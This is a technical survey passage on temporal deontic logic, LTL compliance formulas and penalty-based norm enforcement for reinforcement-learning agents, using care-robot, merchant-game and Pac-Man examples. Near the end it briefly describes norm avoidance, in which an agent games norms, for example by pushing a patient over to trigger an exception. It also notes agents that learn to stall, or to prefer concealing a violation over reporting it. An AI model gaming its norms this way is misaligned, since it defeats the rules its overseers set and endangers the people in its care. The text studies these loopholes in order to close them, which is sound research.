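For most practical norms, compliance formulas need to include time. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true throughout a period, and an achievement obligation requires it to make something true at least once, usually before a deadline. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) adds duties that the agent must meet immediately, and illustrates all three with quarantine rules. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they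 test negative (maintenance). If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must report it before they test negative (achievement). While they are breaking quarantine, they must not report that they are in it (immediate).

Let *c* be the condition that triggers the duty, *p* what the duty requires and *d* the deadline. The formulas also use the weak until operator, W, where *p* W *d* is true if *p* U *d* is true or *p* holds forever.

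| Duty | Compliance formula | Violation formula | Safety property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | G(*c* → *p*) | F(*c* ∧ ¬*p*) | Yes |
| Maintenance until *d* | G(*c* → (*p* W *d*)) | F(*c* ∧ (¬*d* U (¬*p* ∧ ¬*d*))) | Yes |
| Achievement by *d* | G(*c* → (¬*d* W *p*)) | F(*c* ∧ (¬*p* U (*d* ∧ ¬*p*))) | Yes |
| Achievement, no deadline | G(*c* → F *p*) | F(*c* ∧ G ¬*p*) | No |

A ban that ends at a deadline is a maintenance duty in which *p* means that the agent is not doing the forbidden act. The two middle rows follow *Reasoning about Normative Update* by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in which an agent violates a triggered obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state, and a triggered prohibition if the forbidden state arrives before the deadline.

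The ordinary until operator would be wrong here because *p* U *d* requires *d* to happen. A patient who stayed in quarantine forever because no test was available would violate the norm. Soldà and colleagues give this as a reason not to use U for duties whose deadlines may never arrive.

A rule that ends "at midnight" must also specify whether it still applies in the deadline state. In the table, a ban has already lapsed when *d* holds, whereas *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) counts a forbidden act in the deadline state as a violation. Either convention is reasonable. Checking a finite record of an agent's actions for a violation takes time proportional to the record's length.

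A deadline makes any achievement duty a safety property, as it did the medicine duty. Suppose a run violates G(*c* → (¬*d* W *p*)). Then *c* holds at some state *j*, *d* holds at some state *k* ≥ *j*, and *p* holds at no state from *j* through *k*. Every run with the same states through *k* misses the same deadline, so this finite prefix is enough to establish the violation.

This works even if the deadline is an event that may never come, but then the agent may be able to put off the duty indefinitely. A robot that must file a report before it next recharges can comply by not recharging. A deadline set by the clock removes the loophole. The care robot's medicine duty, for example, is

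G(*due* → (*remind* ∨ X *remind* ∨ XX *remind* ∨ …)),

with the last *remind* ten one-minute steps ahead.

The Privacy Act example has no such limit. Its weak-compliance formula contains G((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → F *destroy*), which, like the care robot's open-ended duty to tell a nurse, is not a safety property. An auditor can catch the illegal collection of medical information but can never show that the company has failed to destroy the personal information.

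Alechina and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2016 reply that a real statute would set a time limit, such as the next state, which gives the safety property G((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → X *destroy*). They also suggest replacing *destroy* with "not read until destroyed", ¬*read* U *destroy*. An auditor could then detect a company that reads the data before destroying it, which is an irreparable breach, but not one that hoards the data unread.

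Repeated duties cause another problem. Gorín and colleagues observe that someone who borrows many books and returns only one satisfies "if you borrow a book, you must eventually return a book". Similarly, a single payment can settle any number of traffic fines if the rule only requires payment at some later time. They add a counter to the model and impose a duty to bring the number of borrowed books back to zero.

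*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) describes a similar problem with rent. In an earlier logic of deadlines, performing the required act implied that no violation had ever occurred, so the logic could not represent a tenant who paid in March and defaulted in April. Mellema and Dignum instead label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time.

Soldà and colleagues represent a continuing duty by a special atom, the "repeater", which renews the duty at every state until the deadline passes or another rule cancels it. For example, the duty to quarantine ends when the lockdown ends. A compliance formula can express this cancellation by replacing *d* with "*d* or the lockdown has ended", but the modeller has to add every ground for cancellation by hand. The repeater also keeps the duty in force after the first breach, so that one can count breaches. However,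 deciding whether a set of rules in the full logic has a model can take exponential memory. A fragment that covers all the paper's examples translates into LTL of polynomial size.

### From rules to a list of forbidden states

Governatori's objection that humans must do the legal reasoning first has a partial answer, which is to give the reasoning to a theorem prover. Neufeld and colleagues work with agents that learn from rewards. They write the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic in which a stronger rule can defeat a conflicting one, and generate the compliance formula in four steps:

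1. List every set of atomic statements that could label a state.
2. For each set, let the prover derive the obligations that hold there.
3. If what some obligation requires does not hold in that state, put the set on a list of forbidden states.
4. Write a formula requiring that the agent never enter a state on the list.

The prover handles exceptions and definitions of the form "X counts as Y". If a rule changes, the engineer edits it and reruns the procedure, and no longer has to search for each occurrence of *order*.

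The formula in the paper needs a small correction. It lists only the statements that are true in each forbidden state, but it must also include the negations of the false ones. For example, if the forbidden state is "the robot is in the bathroom, the bathroom is occupied, and there has been no fall", the paper's formula is G ¬(*in* ∧ *occupied*). This also forbids the robot to enter an occupied bathroom after a fall, although the prover had correctly removed that state from the list. The correct formula is G ¬(*in* ∧ *occupied* ∧ ¬*fall*). The problem does not appear in the paper's own examples because the permission in them applies when the agent does *not* have something.

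With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ sets to check, so each added statement doubles the work. Neufeld and colleagues test the method in a game with 29 state labels, and including all of them would give about 537 million sets. However, the procedure needs only the labels that the rules mention, and it runs once, before training.

Extra labels are hard to avoid because the procedure checks each state in isolation. Alechina and colleagues pointed out in their work on normative update that this is impossible with deadlines, because the same state can be a violation after one history and not after another. To be checked in isolation, a state would need a label such as "a reminder is overdue".

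Norms about actions are a problem for the same reason. No label records that the car is stopping, so a rule to stop at a red light puts any state labelled *red light* on the forbidden list, and the car would have to avoid red lights altogether. A rule against drinking while driving leaves the state *driving* off the list, even though drinking in that state is a violation. A second procedure therefore describes each action by its effect, as a step from one kind of state to another, and requires or forbids that step.

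The game shows how well this works. A merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. One set of rules requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may pick up wood if it has none. "Picking up wood" becomes the step from a cell with wood to a cell whose resources have been collected, and the procedure yields

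G((*at wood* ∧ *has wood*) → ¬X *collected*).

The best route under this formula brings exactly one piece of wood to market. The merchant still cuts down a second tree but leaves the wood there, because it gets a small reward for the cutting itself. The route matches the behaviour produced by a "normative supervisor", an earlier system that runs the theorem prover while the agent acts and filters out forbidden actions. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the software for enforcing such formulas was unfinished and Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant routes by hand.

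A stricter version closes that gap by counting cutting as deforestation too. It adds a rule with the same form as section 3 of the Privacy Act: if the merchant may pick up wood, it may also cut it. The procedure handles the linked permissions correctly but not the act of cutting, which it represents as any step from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. If wood is already lying in the next cell, walking there from a cell with a tree also counts as cutting, so a merchant who carries wood is wrongly forbidden to walk there.

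Recording the last action in the state would remove the ambiguity but require more labels. FormaLex does something similar by giving each action a variable that shows whether it is happening or has just happened. The procedure also fails for contrary-to-duty obligations, because full compliance makes them redundant and weak compliance usually makes the original duty redundant.

Neufeld and colleagues say their formulas belong to the safety fragment of LTL, which they define as the formulas built with X, G and F but without U. This does not match the standard definition of safety. Their fragment includes F *destroy*, which is not a safety property, and leaves out the safety property *p* W *d*, because W is defined using U. Their own formulas are unaffected, because they only forbid or require particular states and steps. The mistake would matter if someone gave G(*personal* → F *destroy*)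 to a shield, a filter that blocks actions likely to lead to a violation. The shield would never reach a last moment at which it had to intervene, so the company could keep the data for ever.

### Deontic operators in recent work on AI ethics

A logic can also have both deontic and temporal operators. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) adds the temporal operators to standard deontic logic. O still refers to acceptable worlds, so obligation no longer has to share an operator with "always", and the impossibility proof does not apply.

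The results depend little on the deontic operators, however. One central axiom, that an ethical system is always fair, contains no O. Priya and Rao explain that such axioms describe an idealised system that by definition meets its obligations. A system that breaks a rule is not ethical, and the axioms specify no duties for it afterwards.

One of Priya and Rao's theorems also shows how easily an unbounded "eventually" can mislead. They present it as ruling out intermittent fairness and requiring a system to correct any lapse within a bounded time, but the relevant part of the formula, G(¬*fair* U *fair*), is equivalent to GF *fair*. A system that is fair every other day satisfies it, and so does one whose lapses keep getting longer. Only the separate axiom that ethical systems are always fair excludes them. Priya and Rao also apply their framework to COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders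 will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Using an automated theorem prover, they found that both systems fail some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfy others.

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for software that infers people's mental health from their spending. For example, if a participant withdraws, their consent must be invalid at all later times, and the system must not collect data without valid consent. The solver Z3 found the rules consistent, but in the model it produced, the system collects no data, uses none and has no supervisor. The paper then describes a violation of each rule, and Z3 found every violation impossible. This result was guaranteed because the rules had been entered as constraints that always hold. This is regimentation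 within the logic, and it provides no evidence about whether any real system would comply.

Other projects keep the norms outside the temporal formula. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build a model from lists of obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and query it with a model checker. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use formulas such as "never endanger human life" and attach a priority to each. They also propose temporal rules, for example that an AI system must delete personal information after temporary storage or give assistance within two steps of detecting a threat to life.

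Their sample formula for the emergency rule uses the operator next_a from PSL, a specification language for hardware. In PSL, next_a requires assistance at every step in the window, which expresses a maintenance duty, while next_e requires it at least once, which expresses an achievement duty. For the rule that a human must authorise dangerous actions beforehand, they add a state variable, *authorised*, instead of using past-time operators. The formula is then G(*dangerous action* → *authorised*), and the difficult part is ensuring that only a valid human authorisation can set the variable.

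## Duties after a violation when compliance is a property of runs

A compliance formula sorts runs into two groups, those that comply and those that don't. For a duty that follows a violation, two groups are too few. Suppose the care robot's repair duty has a deadline, so that after a wrongful entry it must leave at once and tell a nurse within three minutes. Here are three of its possible runs:

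| Run | Breaches of the ban | Breaches of the repair duty | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays out | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B: enters wrongly, leaves, tells a nurse in time | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| C: enters wrongly, leaves, tells nobody | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Run A is better than B, and B is better than C, but every formula is either true or false of a run, so it can sort the three runs into at most two grades. If a formula accepts only A, B and C get the same grade, and a robot that has already entered gains nothing by telling a nurse. If it accepts both A and B, the robot has no reason to stay out.

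Temporal logic can still describe each grade separately, as the three formulas for the Privacy Act did, but the order of preference among the formulas has to come from outside the logic.

### Why one of the two duties always drops out

Neufeld and colleagues proved that the problem is general. In the general case, there is a primary obligation, "*p* is obligatory when *q*", and a secondary one, "*r* is obligatory when *s*", where *s* is true exactly when *q* holds and *p* does not. As with the Privacy Act, a weakly compliant run must fulfil the duty that each violation triggers, but here a run with no violations also counts as weakly compliant.

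The first result is that under full compliance the secondary duty is redundant: deleting it from the norms leaves an equivalent compliance formula.

1. A run that complies with all the norms also complies with all of them except the secondary duty.
2. Conversely, suppose a run complies with all the norms except perhaps the secondary duty. It complies with the primary duty, so *q* never holds without *p*.
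3. Then *s* is never true. Nothing triggers the secondary duty, so the run cannot violate it.

Here *R* means that the robot leaves at once and tells a nurse within three minutes. The formula G ¬*wrong* ∧ G(*wrong* → *R*) is equivalent to G ¬*wrong*.

The second result is that the primary duty is usually redundant under weak compliance. The proof assumes that the secondary duty has no repair duty of its own and that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force.

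1. Since nothing can make up for a breach of the secondary duty, a weakly compliant run never violates it.
2. A run that never violates the secondary duty either keeps to the primary duty or makes up for every breach of it. Weak compliance accepts both.
3. So the primary duty excludes no run that the other norms would have allowed.

For the robot, the ban is gone and only G(*wrong* → *R*) remains. The assumption about other norms matters for the Privacy Act because its third section bans collecting medical information as long as collecting personal information is not permitted, so deleting the ban on personal information would also lift the medical ban.

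Weak compliance is a reasonable standard when fulfilling the second duty resolves the violation of the first. The Privacy Act makes destroying the data a defence, so a company that destroys them is not liable for that violation. Gentle murder is different because the victim still dies, and Neufeld and colleagues object that the rule should not become a licence to murder gently. The care robot's case is closer to gentle murder, since telling a nurse lets her check on the patient but doesn't restore the privacy that the ban protects.

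### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried both standards in their merchant game. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas. It can fight, negotiate by handing over everything it carries, or try to escape, though escape always fails in this version. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing one dangerous area. It can avoid a second one, but the route through that area is more profitable.

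The "pacifist" rules require the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, to negotiate. Unloading its goods counts as negotiating. A sensible merchant would therefore unload its goods in the first area and walk around the second.

The procedure that generates formulas from rules aims at full compliance, and here its output is equivalent to G ¬*danger*. The merchant can satisfy this only by never leaving home. Neufeld and colleagues then deleted the primary duty, as the second result suggests, and obtained a formula equivalent to

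G(*danger* → (*carrying* ∧ X ¬*carrying*)).

The best route under this formula goes through both dangerous areas. (Read literally, the formula also forbids a merchant with empty hands to enter one, because it would have nothing to unload.)

The normative supervisor, which uses a theorem prover to filter out forbidden actions at every step, produced the sensible behaviour. If no action is left, a "lesser evil" routine keeps the actions that conflict with the fewest applicable rules. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. In the first dangerous area, no action can still satisfy the ban, but fighting also breaks the duty to negotiate, so the supervisor leaves only unloading.

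The supervisor ranks actions without having to classify whole runs as compliant or non-compliant, but it evaluates them only one step ahead. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route leads down a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor first flags a problem, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally, although a different route would have avoided both.

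### Counting violations

An agent can avoid such traps if it learns about the norms during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward in the long run. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the theorem prover in training to give the agent a fixed penalty for every non-compliant action. The agent learns separate values for its task and for the norms. If it always consults the norms first, the size of the penalty makes no difference, so it needs no tuning.

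Unfortunately, this brings back the yes-or-no verdict, now for single actions. In a dangerous area, fighting and unloading are both non-compliant, so they receive the same penalty. The trained merchant walked around the second area but fought in the first, because fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld's remedy in 2024 was to count. Fighting in a dangerous area breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. The agent now chooses its action in three stages:

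1. Keep the actions with the best long-run record on the norms.
2. Among these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms right now.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest expected reward.

With this rule the merchant unloads in the first area and avoids the second. Neufeld also tested a map with four dangerous areas, where a merchant that avoids the second area must later cross two more. The trained merchant entered the second area voluntarily and so committed fewer violations overall. The supervisor alone could not have predicted that avoiding the second area would lead to more violations later.

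Despite the name "violation counting", the long-run record counts the steps on which the agent breaks any norm, giving less weight to later steps. Breaking five norms in one step counts the same as breaking one. The number of norms broken matters only in the second stage, as a tie-breaker, so an agent could prefer one very bad step to two slightly bad ones. All norms also count equally, and Neufeld leaves weighting them to future work.

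Neufeld computed the number of violations in advance for every relevant combination of labels and action, which took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99%. But the method uses defeasible deontic logic, which has no notion of time, so it cannot handle deadlines.

### Weak constraints

Answer set programming supports weights but has similar trouble with time. In the encoding by Hatschka and colleagues, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a weak constraint that penalises any solution in which the agent violates its primary duty and the secondary duty is not marked as obligatory. A separate, strict rule makes the agent do whatever the solution marks as obligatory. If there is a fence, the solution with the lowest penalty is therefore one in which the fence must be white.

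In the full version of the fence example, a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues had to write this exception into both the primary and the secondary rule, since otherwise a legal seaside fence would have to be white. The care robot's duty to report a wrongful entry likewise needs an exception for falls, because entry after a fall is permitted and there is no wrongful entry to report.

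Hatschka and colleagues tested their filter against the normative supervisor in a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games with their filter, Pac-Man ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with the 0.043 reported for the supervisor, and the average running time was about a third shorter. A harder version added a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost. They attribute that version's lower average score to these pauses, but the score is only indirect evidence that Pac-Man obeyed the duty.

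The filter still checks one move at a time. Hatschka and colleagues admit that a duty such as "see to it that the child stays dry" is cumbersome to encode, because an agent might have to keep the child indoors before any rain falls.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) also have the agent choose the decision with the smallest total weight of violations, and they let norms depend on the agent's beliefs. The best decision given those beliefs may then differ from the best one given the facts. For example, a care robot that wrongly believes the bathroom is empty would not count entering it as a violation. Engesser and Ciabattoni give conditions under which the two decisions coincide and existing optimisation software can find them.

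### An automaton and a penalty for each norm

Normative restraining bolts combine separate penalties with temporal formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted them from an earlier technique named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. Like Anderson's reduction, normative restraining bolts represent a norm by what happens when an agent breaks it.

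The learning agent acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each possible next state, and a reward for each action. Rewards in an MDP can depend only on the present state and action, but whether a deadline has passed depends on the history. The bolt supplies the missing memory as follows:

1. Write a violation formula for each norm. For the merchant, these are F *danger* and F(*danger* ∧ *attack* ∧ ¬*unload*).
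2. Translate each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels and the action at each step and reaches a final state once the violation has occurred.
3. Add the current states of the automata to the state of the MDP, so that the agent can take them into account.
4. Whenever an automaton reaches its final state, subtract that norm's penalty from the reward.
5. Reset the automaton so that it can detect the next violation. For immediate duties and duties with a deadline, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance duties, it returns to its previous state, so every further step in breach costs the agent again.

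Without the reset, the merchant in the merchant game would have entered the second dangerous area as well, because a second violation would not have changed its punishment. With the reset, and with penalties of 5 for entering and 120 for failing to unload, the merchant unloaded in the first area and stayed out of the second. The automata read actions as well as labels, so the formula can mention unloading directly instead of describing it by its effects.

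Every penalty must be applied at a particular step. The method covers immediate duties, maintenance duties and duties with a deadline, all of which provide such a step. Their compliance formulas are safety properties. A duty to tell a nurse "eventually" provides no such step before the run ends.

### Why penalties work better than rewards

The original restraining bolt rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. This works badly for conditional norms, because G(*q* → *p*) is also satisfied as long as *q* never happens. The agent earns the reward at every step where it doesn't break the norm, so it learns to waste time.

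The 2024 paper by Neufeld and colleagues gives a small example. A merchant in a dangerous area can fight its way out, collect ore from a rock and wood from a tree, and take both to market. Each resource earns 50 points on collection and 100 at the market. The norm forbids cutting the tree, and the bolt pays *r* points for every compliant step. Rewards lose value with time, so that a point earned *t* steps from now is worth γᵗ. The merchant has three main options:

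- Obey, and sell only ore: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- Cut the tree, and sell both: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴
- Stay and keep failing to escape, until the game ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points: *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

For the typical value γ = 0.9, obeying beats cutting the tree only if *r* is more than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is about 103.1, and beats staying only if *r* is less than about 60.0. No reward satisfies both conditions.

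If we replace the reward with a penalty of *r* for cutting the tree, obeying is worth about 75.4 points and staying about −10.3, whatever the size of the penalty. Obeying is still worth more than cutting the tree only if *r* exceeds 103.1, but *r* no longer has an upper limit.

### How large the penalties must be

The penalties have to reverse the order in which the care robot's ordinary rewards rank its three runs. Suppose that the robot gains 7 points by taking a short cut through the bathroom and loses 4 by going to tell a nurse. Ignoring the discount for time, run A then earns 0 points, B earns 3 and C earns 7, although A is the best run and C the worst.

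Let *a* be the penalty for breaking the ban and *b* the penalty for breaking the repair duty. The totals become 0 for A, 3 − *a* for B and 7 − *a* − *b* for C. A ranks above B only if *a* is more than 3. B ranks above C only if *b* is more than 4, the amount the robot loses by telling the nurse.

| Run | No penalties | *a* = 5, *b* = 10 | *a* = 2, *b* = 10 | *a* = 8, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
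| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| C | 7 | −8 | −5 | −3 |

Only penalties of 5 and 10 give the right ranking. If *a* is too small, the robot enters freely and reports itself each time, as it may under the weak compliance formula. If *b* is too small, the robot stays out when it can but does not report itself if it ends up inside, a defect shared by the full compliance formula.

The right penalties also depend on all the robot's other rewards. If a change in its duties made the short cut worth 12 points, run B would still be worth 3 points after a penalty of 5, and the robot would start taking the short cut through the bathroom.

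The merchant's penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. A follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), computed the smallest sufficient penalties for the same two norms as 2.9 and 67.7. The original penalties were large enough, but trial and error did not guarantee that they would be. The follow-up lists further drawbacks of tuning by hand: it becomes unwieldy when norms conflict, changing the norms requires retraining the agent, and there is no guarantee that the best policy commits as few violations as possible. Its ordered restraining bolts instead compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

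That computation takes too much computing power for large environments. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) therefore searches for good penalties automatically. It trains neural networks to play Pac-Man with different penalties, trying 100 combinations for each set of norms, and scores the results by the number of violations and the points won.

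One set of norms for Pac-Man contains a contrary-to-duty obligation: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if it eats one, it must stop for a turn. A third, more important norm requires it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so it has to break the ban. With the better of the two learning algorithms, Pac-Man ate about 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the one that the third norm requires. It failed to stop afterwards about three times in a thousand games, compared with more than three times per game on average without norms.

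Larger penalties are not always safer. In a test without the duty to stop, Neufeld and colleagues found that too high a penalty for eating ghosts could make Pac-Man neglect the more important duty to eat one.

Penalties that rank the three care-robot runs correctly may still rank other runs questionably. With penalties of 5 and 10, one concealed entry leaves the robot with −8 points and five reported entries leave it with −10, so it prefers the single concealed entry. Doubling *b* reverses the order. The norms don't determine which is worse, so whoever sets the penalties has to decide.

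## Resolving conflicts between norms with exceptions and priorities

In most of the examples so far, an agent that behaves well from the start can keep all its norms. That isn't always possible. Here are three situations at the care robot's bathroom door, each with a patient inside:

- Exception: the patient has fallen. The fall permission lifts the ban, so the robot violates nothing by entering.
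- Conflict settled by priority: a dose fell due almost ten minutes ago, and the robot can deliver the reminder only by going in. It must either break the ban or miss the deadline. The care home ranks privacy above punctual medicine, so the robot should stay out.
- Dilemma: the situation is the same, but the care home has not ranked the two norms. Whatever the robot does, it violates a norm that nothing outranks.

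The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reserves "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. If a parent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and their child starts choking, the parent's duties conflict, but there is no dilemma because the duty to help the child overrides the promise. The border between exceptions and priorities is less clear, since most people would also say that the duty to keep appointments has an exception when a child is choking.

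Exceptions and priorities differ in what must happen after the robot acts. A robot that entered a room under an exception has nothing to repair. If it missed the medicine deadline because privacy ranked higher, the patient still hasn't had the reminder, and someone should be told. A formalism that treats the overridden norm as if it had never applied cannot trigger that follow-up.

### Dilemmas in standard deontic logic

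Let *r* mean that the robot reminds the patient in time and *e* that it enters. The two duties are O*r* and O¬*e*. This pair is consistent in standard deontic logic (SDL) as long as the clash comes from the circumstances and not from logic. But SDL combines the duties into O(*r* ∧ ¬*e*). If "ought" implies "can", as most people accept, then the robot can remind the patient without entering, which is false. If the duties are logical opposites, such as O*e* and O¬*e*, axiom D makes them contradictory even without that principle.

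Giving up D is not enough, because two conflicting duties still make everything obligatory, as with Chisholm's sentences. Logicians call this deontic explosion. It depends on three principles: two duties can be combined into one, a contradiction implies everything, and a duty extends to its logical consequences (the rule RM). Three families of conflict-tolerant logics each reject or restrict one of these principles.

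The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that all three families lose too many inferences. Suppose Ann has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. She also ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if she visits him, she gives him a letter. The visit has nothing to do with the clashing promises, but none of the families lets us infer that Ann ought to give Tom the letter.

A more cautious repair is to combine duties only when they are compatible. Bas van Fraassen considered this rule in 1973 and ran into a problem that van der Torre and Tan call van Fraassen's paradox. Suppose the robot ought to enter and ought not to enter, and let *q* be "the robot turns off the heating".

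1. From O*e*, RM gives O(*e* ∨ *q*).
2. Since *e* ∨ *q* is compatible with ¬*e*, the new rule combines it with O¬*e* into O((*e* ∨ *q*) ∧ ¬*e*).
3. The formula inside the brackets implies *q*, so RM gives O*q*.

The explosion returns because step 1 leaves no record that O(*e* ∨ *q*) derives only from the duty to enter, which should not be combined with the duty to stay out.

Van Fraassen's solution was to work with the imperatives themselves. In John Horty's later version, we take the largest jointly consistent sets of imperatives, and something is obligatory if it follows from one of these sets. No set contains both "enter" and "do not enter", so it no longer follows that the heating must be turned off. Ann's imperatives form two sets, one with "meet Jones" and one with "do not meet Jones". Both contain the visit and the instruction about the letter, so she ought to hand it over.

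Horty showed that this is closely related to default logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. He also distinguished two ways of using the sets. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one set, and so concludes that the robot ought to remind the patient and also that it ought to stay out. These conclusions describe the dilemma accurately but don't tell the robot what to do. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what follows from every set, and so concludes that the robot ought to remind the patient or stay out, which at least rules out entering and saying nothing.

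### Deriving a verdict from rules

Defeasible deontic logic is also sceptical, but it has a built-in way to rank rules. It is the logic behind the theorem prover in Neufeld's normative supervisor. A set of norms in this logic has five kinds of ingredient:

- Facts, such as "the bathroom is occupied".
- Strict rules, whose conclusions always follow. Neufeld uses them for definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" in a rulebook that forbids proceeding at a red light.
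- Defeasible rules, whose conclusions follow unless something defeats them. The arrow ⇒ₒ introduces an obligation and ⇒ₚ a permission.
- Defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never support one.
- A superiority relation, written >, which ranks conflicting rules.

Because a stronger rule can itself lose to a still stronger one, the logic can represent exceptions to exceptions, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out. The care home might have these rules, where *attended* means that a nurse is already in the bathroom with the patient:

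- *r*₁: *occupied* ⇒ₒ ¬*enter*
- *r*₂: *fall* ⇒ₚ *enter*
- *r*₃: *attended* ⇒ₒ ¬*enter*

with *r*₂ > *r*₁ and *r*₃ > *r*₂.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the exact conditions for deriving a conclusion. Leaving aside obligations given as facts, an obligation to do *q* follows if some obligation rule for *q* applies and every rule for the opposite fails to apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule for *q*. Only an obligation rule can beat a permission or a defeater. A permission to do *q* follows if some permission rule for *q* applies and every obligation rule for the opposite fails to apply or loses.

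Suppose that the patient has fallen and is alone, so the facts are *occupied* and *fall*. The prover reasons as follows:

1. Is staying out obligatory? *r*₁ applies and supports this.
2. *r*₂ also applies and supports the opposite. Only *r*₃ is stronger, and it does not apply because no nurse is there. So the obligation to stay out does not follow.
3. Is entering permitted? *r*₂ applies and supports this.
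4. Of the two obligation rules for staying out, *r*₁ loses to *r*₂ and *r*₃ does not apply. So the permission follows.

Under these rules, the robot may enter but isn't obliged to. A care home that wants the robot to help must add a rule that requires it. If the fact *fall* is missing, perhaps because a sensor failed, *r*₂ doesn't apply and *r*₁ obliges the robot to stay out. If a nurse arrives, *r*₃ overrides *r*₂ and the robot is again forbidden to enter.

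Without the ranking *r*₂ > *r*₁, the permission rule would still block the ban at step 2, but step 4 would fail, so entering would be only weakly permitted. Writing the exception as an obligation instead would be a mistake. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, U-turns are banned at traffic lights except where a sign allows them. If the exception were a stronger obligation rule, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn round. Governatori and colleagues treat Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 in the same way as the care home's ban. The Act forbids credit activities without a licence, so holding a licence becomes the condition of a stronger permission.

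If the superiority relation contains no cycles and the facts contain no clashing duties, the logic never makes the same thing both obligatory and forbidden. The prover also runs in time proportional to the size of the rule set. However, the logic's conclusions don't show dilemmas. In another example of Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is ranked above the other, they block each other, and both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. The conclusion would be the same if there were no rules about parks, so detecting the dilemma requires checking which rules applied.

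### Moving exceptions into the condition

Once the prover has settled when the ban is in force, an engineer can put the answer into the condition of a single norm. The three rules forbid entry when a nurse is with the patient, or when the bathroom is occupied and nobody has fallen. The compliance formula is therefore

G((*attended* ∨ (*occupied* ∧ ¬*fall*)) → ¬*enter*).

This is an immediate duty, and so a safety property.

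But the formula no longer states the permission separately. Suppose the care home decides that the robot may also enter when the patient calls for help, unless a nurse is there. In the rule set, the engineer only has to add one rule, *call* ⇒ₚ *enter*, stronger than *r*₁ and weaker than *r*₃. In the formula, the engineer must change *occupied* ∧ ¬*fall* to *occupied* ∧ ¬*fall* ∧ ¬*call* and, as with the Privacy Act, update every other norm that depends on the ban, such as the repair duty. Rerunning the prover on the changed rules avoids these manual edits.

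Someone also has to identify the exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) suggests that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that reinstate it, may be harder than writing down the norm, and presents an algorithm for extracting such reasons automatically. The thesis also studies what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the norms, and its test settings include agents that defeat a norm by their own actions. The formula above has this weakness because it accepts a run in which the robot knocks the patient over and then takes a short cut through the bathroom, unless another norm forbids the push.

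Priorities can also go into the condition if the current state shows whether there is a conflict. If privacy outranks medicine, the medicine duty gets the condition "unless the patient is still in the bathroom at the deadline". But the robot could perhaps have reminded the patient at minute two, before she went in. A condition checked only at minute ten excuses the robot even if it could have avoided the conflict by planning ahead.

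### Weighing violations over a whole plan

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) treat norm conflicts as a planning problem. Earlier planners looked for the behaviour most likely to satisfy an LTL formula in a Markov decision process. If the norms conflict, every behaviour has zero probability of satisfying them all, so these planners cannot distinguish minor violations from serious ones.

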